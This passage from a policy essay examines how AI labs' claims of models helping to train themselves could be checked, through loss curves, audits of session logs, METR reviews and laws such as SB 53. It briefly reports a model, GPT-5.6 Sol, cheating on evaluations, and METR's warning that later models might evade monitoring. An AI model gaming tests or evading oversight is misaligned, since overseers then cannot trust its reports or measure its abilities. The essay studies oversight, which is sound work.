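A bad test result would be more informative than a good one, because the model must have been capable of this work to have done it, but capability alone doesn't prove that it did. If the released model could not read a log or repair a simple script, it would be hard to believe that a similar version had been doing so every day.

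The competitions also differ from the work in question. They have a fixed score and a small budget, and many such competitions have published solutions that may have been in M2.7's training data. METR warns that agents might do well on "textbook" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading labs use.

METR's own test on the speedrun supports this. It gave six models the code from March 2026, which volunteers had improved 78 times, and let each run spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1%, so they might have gained about 4% for the same money, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

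Both successful models are newer than GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. Their small gains are consistent with what the labs reported in February, because finding a bug is a different task from speeding up code that experts have already tuned. But the small gains are a reason not to treat a report that a model helped debug a training run as evidence that it invented a better way to train.

### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

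The other approach is to check whether a lab's models are improving faster than before, since its AI tools might be the reason. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders unusually good data on this. It includes the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training.

For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

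$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI calls this log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% to 47%.

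*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining changed a great deal in 2026. It does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out RL. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki and published his own company's curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, lists his comparison of OpenAI's losses with a general capability score:

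| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. So OpenAI was making fast progress by other means while its loss curve was nearly flat, and that flat stretch makes the later fall look steeper.

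Loss has also fallen quickly before. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. Even if the two were 14 months apart, loss fell at over 40% of the 2026 rate, and OpenAI had no coding agents like today's.

### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 900. If the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If the new one cuts it into 950 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the average is about 0.95, although the model predicts the file just as well. A change like this could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the old line too flat. It would not explain the fall since February unless OpenAI had switched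 again.

Dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens would remove this problem. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested this after his company tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data. That model uses the same tokenizer and scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A second company can therefore use the test, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun it on OpenAI's models, because their weights are secret.

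The choice of text also matters, because a model that trains on more code will predict code better even if it improves at little else. Pachocki acknowledges that loss on code would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI has said that the held-out dataset is small.

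The steep line also covers less than a year, so one or two models strongly affect its slope. The acceleration could easily be five-fold or ten-fold instead of seven-fold, but it would be much harder to argue that there was none.

### Why the curve cannot identify the cause

OpenAI had more computing power in 2026, and probably better data, more human ideas and more help from AI. All of these can lower the loss, and the curve shows only their combined effect. Loss now falls by 0.156 a year, 0.134 more than before. The curve would look the same whether AI labour accounted for a tenth of that increase or half of it.

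gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that needs no AI labour. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having fixed its problems, the company could apply all of that research and also use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* had already reported on the stall, which many people linked to the disappointing GPT-4.5. gw does not claim that this account is certainly true, only that other explanations have to beat it.

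Better data could have a large effect too. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Data improvements made training 12 times as efficient, and model improvements made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that data may matter less for large models, so these figures do not apply directly to OpenAI.

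But data and AI labour overlap as explanations. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test datasets by trial and error. If Codex wrote the filter that produced a better dataset, a breakdown by data and models would count the gain as coming from the data. Similarly, a kernel that an agent speeds up would appear as extra computing power.

The bend comes in February, and Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, the generation that includes GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI called instrumental in creating itself. But an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex arrived too late to improve the pretraining that had produced it, because pretraining comes before the RL that makes a model useful as an agent. An older model could have helped, but OpenAI's agents logged less than one workday for each human workday until June.

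OpenAI's own explanation fits this. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "only in a smaller part to automation". He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Measures of overall capability present the same difficulty. Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it examined accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, when labs were using more RL and letting models work longer on each answer. The acceleration seems to have come from a new method rather than from AI systems doing research.

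Outsiders also see only the models that companies release. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders who rely on the public record can therefore miss an acceleration, as well as attribute one to the wrong cause.

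### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Outsiders who cannot check a claim directly have to consider why a lab made it. The story of a model that helped to build itself advertises Codex and may attract engineers who want to work with the best tools. Investors also pay attention to signs of rapid progress. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other on METR's chart of the length of tasks that models can complete, and that Wall Street studies the same chart.

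Labs have reasons to understate their progress too. Evidence that AI is automating research can trigger safety obligations, invite regulation and help competitors. Labs usually guard pretraining figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. So a lack of published detail does not imply that a lab has made no progress.

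Securities law can have a similar effect. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, and Mowshowitz suggested that legal restrictions might stop the company from publishing its loss curve before December 14. Kaplan published the curve on December 4, so the law evidently did not rule out earlier publication.

Legal liability can also make a statement more credible. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, compares two accounts of Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining a new model. The company's prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, while its chief executive later presented it to the public as a safety measure. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did move something. But only Anthropic knows the original date, so outsiders cannot check it.

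### Why an admission can outweigh a boast

A lab's statement is stronger evidence when the lab is much more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a lab would boast about its model's help 80% of the time if the help was important and 40% of the time if it was trivial. The boast then doubles the odds that the help was important. If a lab would admit to an embarrassing practice 20% of the time if it had happened and 1% of the time if it had not, an admission multiplies the odds that it happened by 20, even though labs rarely make one. These numbers are invented, but admissions are stronger evidence than boasts because few companies make up embarrassing facts about themselves.

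Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it, which gave critics a reason to distrust the results in the same document. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence that staff used a model this way. It is also fairly strong evidence that the model was Opus 4.6, since Anthropic could have avoided some of the criticism by naming an older one.

The admission's extra credibility does not extend to Anthropic's assurance that the risk was not significant. That assurance was convenient for Anthropic and needs separate evidence. The admission also had some benefit for Anthropic, whose reputation depends partly on being open about risks, but this is more a motive to admit real problems than to invent them.

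OpenAI described the same kind of work on its evaluations as an achievement, so its statement doesn't get that extra credibility. Its footnote on the loss curve is more credible. In February the company wrote that its team was "blown away" by how much Codex had sped up its own development, but in November its chief scientist, Pachocki, gave automation the smaller share of the credit for faster pretraining. A larger share would have helped his case, because in the same essay he called for limits on development and warned that AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. That makes it less likely that he was playing down automation to reassure regulators.

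## What auditors, regulators and staff could confirm

Someone with access to a lab's internal records could check these claims without guessing at the lab's motives. The labs probably already have most of the records needed to settle them, because engineers need those records for their daily work, but very few outsiders ever see them.

### The records that matter

| Record | What it could settle | Who can normally see it | Why a lab would withhold it |
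|---|---|---|---|
| Agent session logs that name the checkpoint | Whether staff used a model, and which one | Staff with access to the logs | They contain secret code, research ideas and sometimes passwords |
| Code changes and their approvals | What the model changed, and who accepted it | Engineers on the project, and the public for open code such as the Codex tool | Training code is a trade secret |
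| Incident tickets | How many faults occurred, and who fixed them | Engineers and their managers | They describe weaknesses that an attacker could use |
| Run histories | Whether a repair improved the run | The training team | They show how much computing power the lab has and how it trains |
| Comparisons with work done without the model | How much time the model saved | Whoever ran the comparison, if anyone did | The result could embarrass the lab or help competitors |

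A launch claim has four parts (use, version, effect and speed), and only speed needs the comparison. The checkpoint's name in the session log is especially valuable because a code change or an incident ticket would look the same whichever model had helped. A log that named only "Codex" would be no clearer about the version than OpenAI's announcement.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives two reasons for blacking out text: it could help people misuse the model, or reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Both are good reasons not to publish a session log, but weaker reasons to keep it from an auditor who has promised confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

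### Checking one claim from start to finish

If a lab claims that an early version of a model debugged its own training run, the auditor first has to agree with the lab on which run and dates the claim covers and which checkpoints count as early versions. Otherwise the lab could count help from any model it owned.

The auditor then needs a complete list of faults. Training software records restarts and alerts automatically, so the auditor can compare those records with the incident tickets and ask about any gaps. The auditor should pick cases from the list at random, because even if the model solved only 5% of 400 faults, the lab could still choose from 20 successes to present. If the model made a real contribution to 24 of 60 sampled cases, it probably contributed to between 29% and 51% of all 400. If it contributed to none of the 60, it probably helped with fewer than 20 of the 400.

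Say one of the 60 is the grader fault from the invented timeline at the start, which the lab credits to checkpoint A. The auditor would go through these steps:

1. Find the session and confirm that checkpoint A answered the requests. The servers should have recorded the hash of the weights they loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Read the session to see who first gave the right explanation. If the engineer typed "could it be the grader?" before the model mentioned it, she deserves much of the credit.
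3. Match the model's proposed repair to the code change that went into the run, and check who approved it and how quickly. Nobody can review 300 lines in 20 seconds.
4. Look at the run history to see whether the scores began to rise after the restart.
5. Copy a checkpoint from before the fault to spare processors and continue training twice, once with the repair and once without.
6. Give the previous model the same logs and harness several times. If it finds the fault just as often, the early version made little difference.
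7. Interview the engineer without her manager and before she rereads the logs.

The interview can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as that a colleague suggested the grader in conversation, or that the engineer found the fault herself and used the model only to write the fix.

Step 5 is expensive but affordable. At Olmo 3's scale, training on 1,024 GPUs for an hour with the repair and an hour without it costs about $4,100. Ten of these tests would cost about $41,000, or 1.5% of the cost of the whole model. A leading lab's run uses far more processors, but an auditor can often reproduce a grader bug on just a few.

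### Where a lab could cheat

A lab could most easily mislead an auditor by omission, such as leaving out sessions in which the model failed or closing the tickets for those sessions as duplicates. The automatic record of restarts helps auditors catch this, but it doesn't include faults that never stopped the run.

A lab could also edit a log afterwards. To make such edits detectable, it could send the auditor a hash of each day's logs during the run. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but logs changed later will no longer match it. The lab has to set this up before the run starts, so it is too late for GPT-5.3-Codex. The hashes also cannot recover a session that the lab never logged.

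The engineer might slant her account in the company's favour, since she may own shares in it and presumably wants to keep her job. The repeat training run is harder to fake if the auditor chooses the fault and watches the test, although the lab still controls the machines.

Even if every step went well, the audit would not show whether the agent made fixing faults faster. The lab could test this by keeping the agent off randomly chosen faults for the first hour, but leaving a cluster idle would be expensive.

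### What labs have shown METR

METR has had unusually good access to Anthropic and OpenAI, but the materials it lists are mostly documents, answers to questions and access to models, not the engineering records this audit would need.

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 from February 11 to March 4, 2026. It received the full report, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It found the five redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, which allowed METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones.

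A second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. It ran from March 6 to April 27. Anthropic gave METR an internal review, some results from its monitoring for faster progress, and the questions from its survey of 16 staff. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the public model had automated a dangerous field of research.

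This review shows what access can reveal. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 thought the model met its threshold. It later told METR privately that one of the five people it had contacted again never directly answered the question. METR therefore judged the public statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

The survey form had two other flaws that readers could not have seen from the published totals. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box. The form also stated at the top that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether it could rule the threshold out. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% and making the wording more neutral.

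OpenAI gave METR a different kind of access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents. But Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. METR estimated that Sol could finish tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks over 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR still did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, partly because of other scores from OpenAI.

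METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported bad behaviour by the model. But it warned that a later model that seemed to misbehave less might just have learned to evade the monitoring, and that outsiders could check this only with deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

### How independent these reviews are

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models. Its agreements with them matter more, because Anthropic could veto both reviews and OpenAI had to approve the report on Sol. Neither company appears to have abused this power. Anthropic removed nothing from the second review, and in the first METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR did not change its conclusions for OpenAI, but it cautioned the public against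 treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

A reviewer who reads the redacted passages can judge whether the lab had a good reason to hide them, but will find it much harder to notice what the lab left out of the document altogether. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz took a fairly positive view of Anthropic's August risk report, but only on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

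METR says it has also tried out risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its first such review for Anthropic came closer to raw records, because the company shared unredacted sample data from its alignment tests (METR, 2025). Those data show how a model behaved in tests but not what it did for Anthropic's engineers.

Government testers have mostly examined what models can do. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the UK institute ran a short test for sabotage and that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the company showed the US government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. Officials could learn from such tests and briefings that a model is dangerous without learning whether it had helped to train itself.

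### Fourteen measures of automation

An audit checks one claim at a time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that labs could track continuously. They rate how feasible each one is and how sensitive the results would be. These eight bear most directly on the labs' claims:

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
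| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of R&D spending that goes on computing | High | Moderate |
| How the lab divides its computing power between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| What agents may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by type of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
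| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI involvement in major decisions | Low to moderate | High |

The other six cover benchmarks, comparisons between people and AI, tests of oversight, tests for misaligned behaviour, gains in computing efficiency, and the number and performance of researchers.

Labs are most likely to publish measures that are easy and not very sensitive, such as surveys, but these are also among the weakest evidence. The measure of defects bears much more directly on the claims about debugging. A lab would take random samples of AI-generated work, including logs of how agents monitored training runs, and record who reviewed each item, what was wrong with it and when somebody noticed. Permission lists would show whether the model could add machines without an engineer's approval, which OpenAI left open about GPU scaling. But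 Chan and colleagues point out that the formal rules may not match what people do.

Other measures need careful interpretation, such as the share of a lab's spending that goes to computing for research. If a lab spends $4 billion on this computing and $1 billion on everything else, the share is 80%. If the price of computing then rises by half, the share rises to 86%, although the agents are doing no more work.

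Chan and colleagues advise companies to track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as other research, how well people still oversee it, and how much of the work it does. Outside organisations could estimate computing use and staff numbers from public sources and design shared surveys. Chan and colleagues advise governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly limited to industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets and could reveal a trend, but they could not confirm a particular lab's claims about a model.

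Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that companies would collect most of the data themselves, so its accuracy would be hard to verify. Outside organisations could reduce this problem by collecting some of the data. They cite a 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and others for third-party audits of leading AI companies. The proposal sets out levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would still work if a company tried to deceive the auditor. Reviews that depend on documents chosen by the lab fall far short of the top level.

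### OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

In its September report, OpenAI argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Its broader June proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for CAISI to treat RSI as an urgent priority and develop standards for independent assessments that keep policymakers informed, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Pachocki went further on enforcement. Kahn reports that he wants the labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become compulsory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

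Public tracking would be most useful if every lab measured the same thing. OpenAI counts agent-workdays and Anthropic counts merged code, and each uses its own models to judge success. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the obligations in OpenAI's proposal form a sequence, and that the most important ones depend on steps the proposal does not mention. For recursive self-improvement, one such step would be agreeing on what counts as a successful task. Someone would also need access to the logs, or the public would only get more figures it could not check.

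OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws that regulate the same risks. If Congress did this before CAISI had working standards, labs could report less than they do now.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers "managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted by Chan and colleagues). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

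| Rules | What a lab must report about internal use | To whom | Do they cover training, deployment and evaluation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, with regular summaries of its assessments | The framework goes to the public, the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services | Not by name |
| RAISE Act | How it manages catastrophic risk, in a framework similar to California's | The public and a new state office | Not by name |
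| EU Code | How it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models | The EU's AI Office | Training and evaluation, but not deployment by name |

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A lab that uses its model to debug a training run therefore has to mention this only if the work bears on a risk of that size. Even then, the lab could describe its general approach without naming the model or the run.

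The EU Code covers the claims in this case much more closely. A company that signs it has to describe, in a report, a model's role in building and testing other models, and the AI Office can ask for more detail. The public does not normally see this report. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European rules. The framework serves as the company's public summary, but it describes procedures rather than what a particular model did.

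Another weakness is that the report to the AI Office is due when a company puts a model on the European market, and by then staff may have used the model for months. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them.

### Staff who know that a claim is false

An engineer who worked on a training run could expose a false claim about it without an audit, but her legal protection depends on what the claim was about. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. If a lab falsely said that people had checked all of a model's repairs to its dangerous-capability tests, the statement could break this rule. A false claim that Codex had fixed a training run probably would not, because it is about engineering rather than catastrophic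 risk.

SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps training runs going may not qualify. Older California law would still protect her if she told a government agency about something she reasonably believed to be illegal. The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's general employment law. Companies that sign the EU Code promise not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns about serious risks with the authorities.

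Securities law may be more useful against an exaggerated launch claim. If a company misleads investors about how much its models speed up its research, that could be fraud, provided the exaggeration is important enough to affect an investor's decision. Federal law protects employees who report such fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A false figure for the share of work that agents do would be riskier for the company than a phrase like "instrumental in creating itself", which is so vague that a lawyer could defend it easily.

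The engineer's protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list outside auditors, so she could not count on the same protection if she took her evidence to METR.
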